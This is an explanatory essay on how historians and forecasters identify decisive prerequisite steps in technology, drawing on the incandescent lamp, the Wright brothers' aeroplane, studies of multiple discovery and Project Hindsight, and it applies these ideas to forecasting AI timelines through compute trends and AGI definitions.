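# Decisive steps in technological development and their use in forecasting AI timelines

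## Development paths, prerequisites and timeline forecasts

Most technologies depend on earlier ones. A device may need a material that nobody can yet make or a power source that nobody has yet built, and until then it remains a design or a laboratory prototype. Historians of technology trace these dependencies to explain why an invention came when it did. Forecasters use them, along with measured trends, to estimate when a future technology might arrive. In recent years they have argued most about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

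### The incandescent lamp

An incandescent lamp gives light when an electric current heats a thin conductor, the filament, until it glows. The British chemist Humphry Davy did this with a strip of platinum in 1802. Inventors were patenting lamps by the 1840s, and around 1850 Joseph Swan, in England, was making filaments from carbonised paper. None of these lamps was much use. Platinum was expensive, and it melts not far above the temperature at which it starts to give good light. Carbon withstands far more heat, but hot carbon burns in air, and the piston pumps of the time left enough air in the glass bulb to ruin the filament quickly.

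In 1865 Hermann Sprengel, a German chemist working in London, described a pump with no piston. Drops of mercury fall down a narrow glass tube, and each drop seals the tube and pushes a little trapped air out at the bottom. The process is slow, but it can lower the pressure in a bulb to about a millionth of an atmosphere, and a carbon filament lasts in that vacuum. Swan went back to the problem with a Sprengel pump and showed a carbon lamp in Newcastle in the winter of 1878–79. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, a 1992 article in *Material History Review*, recounts that Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, also used mercury pumps and in 1879 found a filament that would glow for hours.

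A prerequisite, or enabling step, is a discovery, device, material or method without which a given route to a technology cannot work. The high vacuum was a prerequisite of the carbon lamp, but not of electric light in general. From 1913 manufacturers made lamps with a tungsten filament in an inert gas, and although they still had to get the air out of the bulb, the finished lamp did not depend on a high vacuum. It is harder to establish whether a prerequisite was also decisive, meaning that the technology would have been delayed by a long time without it, and that term needs its own definition.

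Edison's lamp came fourteen years after Sprengel's pump, partly because a useful lamp needed cheap current as well as a good vacuum. Batteries cost far too much for lighting houses, and good generators became available only in the 1870s. The current also had to reach the customer. A lamp that uses power *P* at voltage *V* draws a current *I* = *P*/*V*, and a supply wire of resistance *r* wastes *I*²*r* as heat. Doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the waste to a quarter. Edison therefore wanted a thin filament of high resistance, which runs at a fairly high voltage and a low current and so can be supplied through thinner copper wires.

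### First version, practical version, diffusion

Edison told the press in 1879 that he had perfected the electric light, and shares in gas companies fell. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* calls the lamp merely the first step. Over the next few years, Edison's team designed the switches, conductors, meters and generators needed for a commercial supply. Edison's company opened its first central power station, on Pearl Street in New York, on 4 September 1882. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the station had six 27-ton generators and nearly 100,000 feet of underground copper wire. It began with 59 customers and did not make money at first.

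Electric light has several reasonable arrival dates. Invention is the making of the first version, the first device that works at all. For the electric lamp that could be 1802, if a briefly glowing strip of platinum counts. The practical version is the first one good enough to be worth using. For the lamp that means 1879, or 1882 if the lamp has to come with a supply of current that a customer can buy. Diffusion is the spread of the practical version among the people who could use it, which took most of a lifetime for the lamp. The share of American homes wired for electricity rose from 10 to 70 percent between 1910 and 1930, according to Scientific American's *The Science and Art of Electricity, 1914*. The 1940 census, the first to ask about lighting, found electric light in 78.7 percent of occupied homes.

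Diffusion has prerequisites too. Edison's 110-volt direct current could not travel economically much more than a mile, because longer lines needed copper wire that was too thick. Alternating current solved this, since a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. But transformers reached the market only in the 1880s, and even then direct current remained in use for decades, partly because city governments did not want to give up their small local networks to large regional ones. Complete knowledge of filaments would have done little to help a forecaster in 1879 predict these delays.

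Economists define the stages of development slightly differently. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, uses "invention" for the first occurrence of an idea and "innovation" for its first commercial use, and reports that lags of several decades between them are not uncommon. He gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who had fairly advanced ideas for an aeroplane but lacked the materials, the production skills and above all a power source, so the idea had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Fagerberg also cites the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who thought it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as one well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. The first versions of almost all important innovations were crude and unreliable, and later improvements may matter more economically than the original. Any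 date for an invention therefore depends on a choice about what counts, which should be stated along with the date.

### The historian's question and the forecaster's

A historian studying which steps mattered in the lamp's development has a finished lamp, so she knows that at least one route works and that people eventually met every requirement along it. She can also compare the lamps that failed with the ones that succeeded, and so identify the vacuum as the difference.

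A forecaster has to work out which steps remain and how long they will take. Someone who examined one of Swan's early lamps in 1860 could have seen that the filament burned because the bulb still held air, and could reasonably have guessed that pumps would improve. But they could not have told from the lamp whether that would take five years or fifty, and if they had thought only about pumps, they would have overlooked the need for a generator. A list of missing steps may be incomplete, and it may belong to a route that never works. Even a complete list for the right route gives no date until the forecaster estimates how long each step will take. The prerequisite that arrives last, called the binding constraint, then sets the earliest possible date.

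Forecasters do not always mean the same thing by a forecast. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the term to include predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance or rate of diffusion. Evidence about one of these may be useless for predicting another, so the council puts framing the question before collecting data.

### Timeline forecasts and their targets

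A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined capability will exist. It can be written as a function *F*(*t*), the probability that the capability exists by date *t*. For example, a forecast might give *F*(2030) = 0.2, *F*(2040) = 0.5 and *F*(2070) = 0.8. The median is then 2040, meaning the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to exist by that date. The remaining 20 percent is the probability that the capability arrives after 2070 or never.

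People usually quote only the median of a forecast, which leaves out a lot of information. Two forecasters could share a median of 2040 while one puts 20 percent on the years before 2030 and the other puts just 2 percent. They would seem to agree, but would give very different advice to someone deciding whether to prepare for an arrival in the 2020s. The full distribution also makes it clear that a single outcome rarely refutes a forecast. If the capability appeared in 2029, that would count little against the first forecast but much more against the second.

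A timeline forecast is meaningful only if its target is defined first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) calls for targets that are well specified and can later be checked unambiguously. It gives a successful example from chess. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which put a program ahead of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year. Chess has an agreed numerical rating, and anyone can see whether a program beats the champion. Most AI forecasts have aimed at something like general machine intelligence, for which no comparable scale existed.

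For AI the usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definitions vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that resemble those of the lamp. A system with the capability may first exist only inside the company that built it. Later it becomes part of widely used products and workflows, and later still it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

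It is uncertain how far apart these stages will be for AI. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Launching an online service doesn't require laying copper cables under streets, so the slow spread of electric light is weak evidence about how fast people will start using a new AI system, though it may be better evidence about how long firms take to reorganise their work around one.

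The wording of the target can matter even when the stage stays the same. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, which they think full automation requires. That seems doubtful, because respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. The main difference was that one question was about tasks and the other about occupations, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. If that is right, most of the gap is a response to phrasing, and neither median is very reliable as a date.

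### Compute, training runs, data centres and doubling times

Many forecasts of AI start from the growth of computing, and a few terms come up constantly.

Compute is the computing work or capacity used to develop and run AI systems. The word can mean an amount or a rate, which *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats as a stock and a flow. The amount is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and the rate is FLOP per second. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

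A training run is the single large computation that produces an AI model. The developer feeds the model large amounts of text, images or other data, and the computation adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for lawmakers by a US congressional commission on China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

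A data centre houses the machines. Its basic element is usually the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. Servers hold the GPUs, racks hold the servers, and fast networks join the racks into clusters that can work on one training run. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes a site of 8,000 racks that draws about a gigawatt of power, costs 35 to 60 billion dollars to build and delivers about 10²² FLOP per second. In theory, such a site could repeat the Grok 4 run in 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²² = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A real run would take much longer, because chips run below their peak rate when they sit idle until data or other chips' results arrive.

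A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a doubling time of nine months for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which is a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be 16 times as large after three years (four doublings) and about a thousand times as large after seven and a half years (ten doublings).

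These calculations are very sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI also reports that the same quantity was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, doubling about every four and a half months. Extending that pace would have put the thousandfold increase less than four years away. The National Research Council cautions that extrapolation in general works only while the forces behind a trend persist, and the 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and a new generation of Nvidia chips.

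Even a trend that holds perfectly only predicts when a given amount of compute will be available. To predict when a capability will arrive, a forecaster must also estimate how much compute it requires and be right that nothing else is missing. In 1860, for example, Swan's filaments burned out because he lacked a better pump, and more batteries would not have helped.

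## What makes a step decisive

Swan's lamp needed a better pump to last, but that alone does not make the pump decisive. People use "decisive" for at least four properties, which often belong to different steps in the same history. The history of the aeroplane is a good example of how they differ.

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew gliders on the North Carolina coast from 1900 to 1902 and fitted an engine only in 1903. They made four powered flights on 17 December 1903. *The Achievement of Flight* begins its history of American aerodynamic research with Orville's telegram home, in which he reported that the longest flight lasted just under a minute.

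A step is necessary if the route taken to the technology required it. The Wrights' machine needed an engine, wings that could carry it, and some way for the pilot to balance and steer. A step is sufficient if the technology follows once someone has taken it. None of these was sufficient alone. By the autumn of 1902, the brothers could bank and turn a glider at will but still had no aeroplane.

The last step before a technology works may not determine when it works. For the Wrights, the last step was the engine, which their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built in about six weeks in the winter of 1902–03. But they could have had a good enough engine built some years earlier. The date of their first powered flight depended on control, the method of balancing and steering, because the brothers would not put an engine on a machine they could not yet fly.

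An inventor's use of an earlier device also doesn't show that the invention required it. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. In one of its examples, the chain drive that turned the Wrights' propellers came from bicycles. In another, the revolving mechanism in an astronomer's 1874 camera came from the Colt revolver. But belts or gears might have turned the propellers, and people had built revolving mechanisms long before Colt.

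A better measure of decisiveness is the delay that the step's absence would have caused. If the technology arrived at date *T* and would have arrived at *T*′ without the step, the counterfactual delay is *T*′ − *T*. A step is decisive if this delay is large, and how large it must be depends on the purpose. A delay of three years could settle a war or a patent dispute but hardly matter in a history of transport.

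"Without the step" can mean that a particular person didn't take it or that nobody did. If the Wrights had never worked on flight, someone else might have worked out how to control an aircraft, and the delay would have been the time that person needed. If nobody had ever worked it out, flight would have had to come by some other method, if there was one. Replaceability is how soon another person would have taken the same step or a different step would have served the same purpose.

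### A model of routes and dates

A route to a technology opens when its latest prerequisite arrives. Someone then has to put the pieces together, which takes a further waiting time. If there are several routes, the technology appears by whichever finishes first:

*T* = min over routes of (max of the route's prerequisite dates + its waiting time)

Suppose that route A needs two prerequisites, which arrive in 1850 and 1870, and has a waiting time of ten years, so it delivers the technology in 1880. Route B needs one prerequisite, which arrives in 1875, and has a waiting time of twelve years, so it would not deliver until 1887. If the 1870 prerequisite had never arrived, the technology would have come by route B in 1887, a delay of seven years. If a second discoverer had supplied that prerequisite in 1873, route A would have delivered in 1883, a delay of three years.

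A prerequisite that arrives before the binding constraint has slack, which is the number of years it could be delayed without delaying the technology. In route A the 1850 prerequisite has twenty years of slack, so a fifteen-year delay would not affect when the technology arrives, but a twenty-five-year delay would push it back by five years.

Delays measured in this way cannot be added together. Suppose two prerequisites of the only available route both arrive in 1870, and each would have come ten years later without its discoverer. Each discoverer then has a counterfactual delay of ten years, but losing both would also have delayed the technology by ten years, not twenty. If there are instead two routes that finish in the same year, losing either one causes no delay, but losing both could delay the technology by decades. So a historian cannot divide the credit for an invention by removing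 one step at a time and adding up the delays.

The formula also treats the dates as independent, which they seldom are. Prerequisites have prerequisites of their own, so each date in the formula is itself the result of an earlier calculation of the same kind. Asterisk's essay describes technologies as a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows that never loop back to where they started. A delay to an early technology in this network can also delay the later ones that depend on it.

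### The aeroplane worked through

Three prerequisites for flight were a light engine (1885), measurements from gliders (1895), and control (1902), though these dates are rough and illustrative. With a waiting time of one year after the last prerequisite, flight comes in 1903.

| Prerequisite | Date | Slack | Flight if it comes 5 years later | Flight if it comes 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
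| Light engine | 1885 | 17 years | 1903 | 1906 |
| Glider data | 1895 | 7 years | 1903 | 1916 |
| Control | 1902 | none | 1908 | 1923 |

Delaying control by five years delays flight by five years, but the same delay to the engine has no effect. The row for glider data shows much more slack than there really was, because the Wrights built on that data. They began with the measurements of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made about two thousand glides before he died in a glider crash in 1896, and corrected them with tests in a small wind tunnel. If control had to come seven years after the glider data, as it does in these dates, a five-year delay to the data pushes control to 1907 and flight to 1908.

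Many people who worked on flight would have objected to the first row, because for half a century the engine had looked like the main obstacle. The steam engine on the airship that Henri Giffard flew in 1852 gave three horsepower and weighed 462 pounds with its fittings, or 154 pounds per horsepower, according to an article by the engineer Octave Chanute reprinted by Today in Science History. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, recalled in *Artificial and Natural Flight* that designing a flying machine had been simple but that the engine was always too heavy.

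Edison thought so too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* describes how he used an electric motor to spin rotors on an upright shaft, measured their lift with a platform scale, and concluded that an engine could weigh no more than three or four pounds per horsepower. He then tried an engine that ran on ticker tape soaked in nitrates, until a whole roll exploded and burned one of his assistants.

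Edison's figure was probably about right for a machine that lifts itself straight up, but he mistook it for a requirement of flight in general. A wing moving forward carries the same weight with much less power. The Wrights' 1903 engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 180 pounds. That is 15 pounds per horsepower, four or five times what Edison thought allowable.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, got engine weight down to Edison's range. *The Langley Aerodrome* describes the years he spent lightening a small steam engine until it produced over one horsepower for less than seven pounds, not counting water. In 1896 a pilotless model with such an engine flew more than half a mile. For his full-sized machine, his assistant Charles Manly built a 52-horsepower petrol engine that weighed about four pounds per horsepower. The machine fell into the Potomac River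 twice in the autumn of 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The crashes show that an excellent engine was not sufficient, but they are poor evidence about control, because the frame or the launching gear seems to have failed before the pilot could do much.

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture to Chicago engineers, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into the wings, the power, and balancing and steering in the air. He judged the wings and the power already solved "to a certain extent", so he thought the difficulty lay in control.

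The 1885 date for the engine is generously early, since the first petrol engines of the 1880s weighed about a hundred pounds per horsepower or more. But the model gives the same answer for any engine date up to 1902, so this hardly matters for the claim that control set the date.

The Wrights may have been more replaceable than their discovery. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre closed circuit in January 1908, a little over three years after the Wrights first flew a full circle. Without the Wrights, the delay would probably have been longer than three years, because Chanute had described their gliders to a Paris audience in 1903 and the French had been copying what they understood of the gliders.

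### Why others name the engine

Other writers draw a different conclusion from much the same facts. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a 2026 blog post on Brian Potter's estimates, dates a sufficiently powerful light engine to about 1880 and the earliest feasible powered flight to the late 1880s, which makes the engine the binding constraint.

The two verdicts differ over what counts as a prerequisite. If a team has to wait for control, the route opens in 1902 and the waiting time is one year. If a determined team with an engine could have found control by trial, the route opens in 1885 and the waiting time is eighteen years, which includes the time spent finding control. Both descriptions give 1903, and we can't use the historical record to choose between them because they differ on what an imagined team could discover for itself.

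A team that set out to build an airplane in 1885 could arguably have discovered how to control one. The Wrights took about four years, working part-time with their own money, and used little besides wood, wire, cloth and a home-made wind tunnel. Their method required no material that was unavailable in 1885. But they started from Lilienthal's tables and a braced biplane glider that Chanute had tested in 1896. The earlier team would have had to do most of that work too, which might have taken ten years and would certainly have been dangerous. It would also have needed a lighter engine than it could buy. If an adequate engine really became available only in the mid-1890s, the supposed delay in inventing the airplane was much shorter.

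The same generous assumption could remove the engine from the list too. Manly built his because no manufacturer could supply one, so a team with enough money might have made a light engine years before it could have bought one. No step is a constraint for a team that can discover everything itself, while every part, even one that took an afternoon, is a prerequisite for a team that can discover nothing. Anyone who claims that some step was the binding constraint therefore needs to specify how many people, how much money and how many years the imagined team has. Control seems the better answer for a few enthusiasts like those who worked on flight in the 1890s, but for a well-funded national programme it might well be the engine.

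### Would someone else have taken the step?

Sociologists have long asked whether a discovery would have happened anyway. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. *Simultaneous Invention* quotes one of their examples, the discovery of sunspots by four astronomers in four countries, all in 1611. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. The steamboat was an easy case for them, because once boats and steam engines existed, someone was very likely to combine them.

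Ogburn answered the objection that many inventions have only one inventor by pointing out that nobody has reason to make an invention again once it is widely known. A single inventor is therefore no evidence that others could not have made it. He was less confident about predicting dates. He thought the aeroplane had depended on many factors besides a light and powerful engine, and that nobody could describe such conditions fully enough to say exactly when an invention was due.

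Some entries in the list are weak. It names both the Wrights and Langley as claimants to the flying machine, although Langley's only successful machines carried no pilot. It credits the incandescent lamp to claimants from 1838 and 1846, about two decades or more before Sprengel's pump. Ogburn and Thomas said their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often much more complete than another's. They also credited the conservation of energy to several people in or around 1847, but the historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that its supposed co-discoverers had not all found the same thing. These faults are serious for estimating delay, because a second person who had only half the idea might have needed another twenty years to find the rest.

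The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument much further. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that discoveries made once, "rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". He thought all discoveries were multiples in principle, and that most apparent exceptions arose because the first publication had stopped everyone else. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one piece of evidence: Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810, and others made them again without knowing of his work. Another piece of evidence, which John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible, is scientists' worry about priority. Those who hurry into print presumably believe that somebody else is close to the same discovery.

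Cavendish is better evidence than scientists' worry about priority, because his silence worked as a natural experiment. Nobody heard of his discoveries, and others later made them again. But some of these repetitions came decades later, so even a step that would have come anyway could have been long delayed. The worry about priority shows only that scientists expect rivals, and they are more likely to expect them on popular problems.

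Merton (1963) made a more careful claim than the slogan people took from it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that inevitability holds only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians know who made a discovery, he pointed out, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists, and how able, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders put fewer people on a problem to save money on duplicated work, a discovery that had seemed inevitable might not come for a long while.

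He also allowed for genius. He thought a great scientist's discoveries would all have come eventually, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them. In the model's terms, such a person shortens the waiting time on many routes at once. S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of Ogburn's generation, went further and saw no sign that any important invention had needed an individual's genius. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes that view to argue against it in Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025). He asks whether Steve Jobs of Apple was really replaceable. He relies largely on the testimony of people who knew Jobs, but their admiration doesn't show how long anyone else would have taken to do the same work.

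### Counting only the successes

A simple probability model shows how multiple discovery can be common even when many possible discoveries are not made. Suppose that many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery in some period. If an average of μ people succeed, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that exactly *k* people make the discovery is μᵏe^(−μ)/*k*!. With μ = 1, about 37 percent of the possible discoveries are made by nobody in that period, 37 percent by one person, and 26 percent by two or more. A historian sees only the discoveries that somebody made, and about 42 percent of those were made by more than one person. This could seem to be strong evidence that discoveries are inevitable, even though over a third of those within reach were not made in that period.

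Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson model on a large scale. They looked for papers that displace an earlier one, in the sense that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing what it was built on. For each paper they counted the later papers that cite it alone (*N*ᵢ), those that cite both it and its references (*N*ⱼ), and those that cite only its references (*N*ₖ), and calculated

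*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

A high score means the paper largely replaced its predecessors. Among 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores, those that shared the same most-cited reference were treated as multiple discoveries. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, used different methods to rework a result of Kurt Gödel's in 1936 and 1937.

Far more discoveries had many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. Merton's own 264 cases had the same long tail, as did a later collection of 1,434. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton used the wrong mathematics but was right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

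The conclusion seems too strong. Their sample contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how many breakthroughs people missed. The long tail may even be evidence against inevitability. A natural explanation for it is that μ varies a great deal, because many people work on some problems and hardly anyone works on others. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have μ = 1.9 and half have μ = 0.1. The average is still 1, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37 to 53 percent. It is also doubtful that the discoveries were independent. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper on DNA and James Watson and Francis Crick's as independent proposals of the double helix, but Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory.

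A better test is to take all the work in a field and measure how much of it someone else duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several such studies. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that the chance of another researcher publishing the result first was about 2.5 percent on any one project. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein structures in a common database before publication, and two or more teams had worked independently on 2.9 percent of those structures. The rate for American patents was about 0.02 percent, but that counts only formal disputes over who invented first.

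Clancy uses these rates to roughly estimate replaceability. If someone drops an idea and another person has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it in each following year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). At 10 percent a year, that chance is 12 percent. The median wait for the second discoverer is 27 years at a constant 2.5 percent a year, and between six and seven years at 10 percent.

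The chance is unlikely to stay constant. It may rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as a field moves on, and it differs a lot between ideas. Proteins that looked important in advance attracted many more teams, and the most popular group in the database had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy concludes that an idea is unlikely to depend on a single team if people can see in advance that it will matter, but is more easily missed if its importance becomes clear only afterwards.

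Periods when scientists could not read each other's work are a useful check because they remove the complication Ogburn noted, that publication stops people from repeating a discovery. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might know about it, so a capable community had gone without the result for decades. But economists who studied the renewed contact found no clear sign that it greatly improved mathematics as a whole, perhaps because both sides had already found, or heard about, the most important results.

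This evidence supports a weaker claim than Merton's. Important discoveries that many people are looking for usually have a second discoverer within a few years, so they are seldom decisive in the sense that they would have come much later without the first. Steps that would have been long delayed are more likely to be ones that few people were pursuing. The aeroplane fits this fairly well. Edison, Maxim and Langley all worked on engines, as did the car industry for its own purposes. Few people tried to learn to balance a machine by going up in it, and those who did were often killed. Percy Pilcher, a British glider pilot who had built a powered triplane, was a plausible second discoverer until he died in a crash in 1899.

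### Usher's strategic inventions and Hughes's reverse salients

Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian at Harvard, divided invention into four stages in *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929, revised in 1954). First, someone perceives a problem. Second, events or earlier work bring together the materials for a solution, which Usher called setting the stage. Third, the solution comes in an act of insight, and fourth, critical revision makes it work. He reserved the term strategic invention for a major advance that combines many smaller inventions, each of which has gone through similar stages. He rejected both the theory that inventions come from lone geniuses and the theory that they come of their own accord.

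The Wrights' aeroplane is a strategic invention on this definition. It combined Lilienthal's curved wings, Chanute's bracing and the petrol engine with an insight that Wilbur had in 1899. While idly twisting a long cardboard box, he saw that he could twist a pair of wings in the same way to keep an aircraft level. He and Orville needed another three years to turn the insight into reliable control, and they had to add a movable rudder to do it.

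Usher's setting of the stage corresponds to the arrival of the last prerequisite, and his insight and revision correspond to the waiting time. Ogburn thought that somebody would soon combine the pieces once they were available, while Usher thought that a well-set stage made the insight more likely but didn't guarantee it. Either view fits the model if the waiting time is a probability distribution, narrow for Ogburn and wide for Usher.

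In *Networks of Power* (1983), Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, used the military term "reverse salient" to explain what draws inventors to one problem and not another. In war, a reverse salient is a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind, and the whole advance may stall until it catches up. In a growing technological system, it is the part that lags behind the rest. Engineers notice the lag, define it as a set of critical problems and concentrate on solving them. When they cannot solve them within the existing system, they may create a rival one. For example, the short range of Edison's direct current was a reverse salient, and the rival system used alternating current.

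A reverse salient is a lagging part of a system that already works. Like a binding constraint, it means that progress elsewhere does little good until someone deals with it. But it only slows growth or raises costs, whereas a missing prerequisite prevents a first version altogether. People can usually see a reverse salient at the time, and a visible problem attracts competitors, which ought to make any one person's solution less decisive. For example, alternating current lacked a good motor in the 1880s, and in 1888 Galileo Ferraris in Turin and Nikola Tesla in New York independently announced motors based on the same principle.

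Engineers can also apply Hughes's idea within a single machine. Langley built his models so light that they were always close to breaking, and when one broke, he found the weakest part and strengthened it. He did this for years. This is a good way to improve an existing part that lags behind the others, and it gave him a model that flew well with nobody aboard. But he was much less likely to learn this way that a pilot would need a means of balancing the machine, because the models were designed to keep themselves level.

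## How historians trace the steps behind a finished technology

Before anyone can estimate how long a missing step would have delayed a technology, they need a list of the steps that led to it. Historians usually compile this list by starting from a version that works, identifying what it has that earlier versions lacked, and tracing each difference back to whoever introduced it.

The main difference between the successful carbon lamp and earlier attempts was the vacuum, so a historian tracing the lamp's origins would next study Sprengel's pump, which produced it. The pump relied on Evangelista Torricelli's discovery in the 1640s that a tall column of mercury leaves an empty space above it, and Torricelli also had predecessors. This search could continue indefinitely, so the historian needs a rule for when to stop.

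The historian then has to classify each step, and the answer can depend on whether she goes by what was produced or by the motive. Sprengel produced a pump, which is a piece of technology. But he was a chemist who wanted a better pump for his laboratory, not a better lamp, so by motive his work could pass for pure research.

Finally, the historian weighs the steps against each other. Ideally she would estimate how much later the technology would have arrived without each one, but each estimate takes a separate investigation, so most studies have simply counted the steps.

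### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s, American government agencies began using this method on a large scale to find out whether their research spending was worthwhile. The largest study was the Defense Department's. Its final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.

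For each system, a team of scientists and engineers looked for science or technology that the system's predecessor had not used. They asked the designers where each new idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the originator. Each team had about three months per system.

They counted "research or exploratory development events", each of which was a novel idea together with the work in which someone first examined or tested it. If an engineer thought of a new bearing for a gyroscope and showed that it could carry a load, that was one event, but building a prototype gyroscope with the bearing was not part of it.

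The teams documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a longer search would have found. They classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. A specific weapon's requirements had prompted 61 percent of the events, and the general needs of a class of weapons had prompted another 27 percent. Less than 0.5 percent came from people whose main aim was to extend knowledge. Recent science suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something in only two cases: the transistor and its relatives, and the thermal battery.

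The teams also found that almost no single event, or small group of events, accounted for much of a weapon's improvement. Five to seven events made a new howitzer lighter than the old one and gave it about 40 percent more range. The second version of the Minuteman missile needed about 50 more events than the first. A typical advanced system combined dozens to hundreds of advances, each fairly insignificant alone. The report says the first atomic bomb was probably an exception, since a few discoveries in physics seem to explain most of it.

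This finding depends partly on what counts as one event. The study divided long programmes of work into many pieces so that each event would be short enough to have a single manager. The more finely an investigator divides a history, the less any one piece will seem to matter.

The teams also gave every event the same weight. They argued that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had still been large and leaky, so both advances were equally valuable. The philosopher Karl Kreilkamp, who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected that this made the transistor just one item among hundreds. The teams' argument confuses being necessary with being decisive, since several firms could perhaps have improved the capacitor within a year. But the transistor may not have been decisive either, because two German physicists working in France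 built one independently within about a year of Bell Laboratories.

*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, is most useful to forecasters for its findings on timing. Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10 percent of the innovations behind the newer weapons existed when engineers designed the older ones. About 41 percent of the innovations for the Lance missile, and 60 percent of those for the second Minuteman, came after development of the weapon had begun.

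In at least three cases, including Lance, the department started development only after being wrongly assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed this to engineers extrapolating from experience, which works less well the more advanced the system is. These engineers could not list all the missing steps, even though they had a working predecessor to study and were about to build its replacement.

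The teams traced no failures for comparison because they thought failure was too hard to define. They cited the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a lot of technology for other weapons. Their point is fair, but studying only successes invites hindsight bias.

### TRACES

The Defense Department circulated a preview of its results in 1966, which alarmed supporters of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research, commissioned its own study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. The study appeared in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES.

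The TRACES researchers studied five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a method of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them. They set no limit on how far back they would look, and some of their histories go back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

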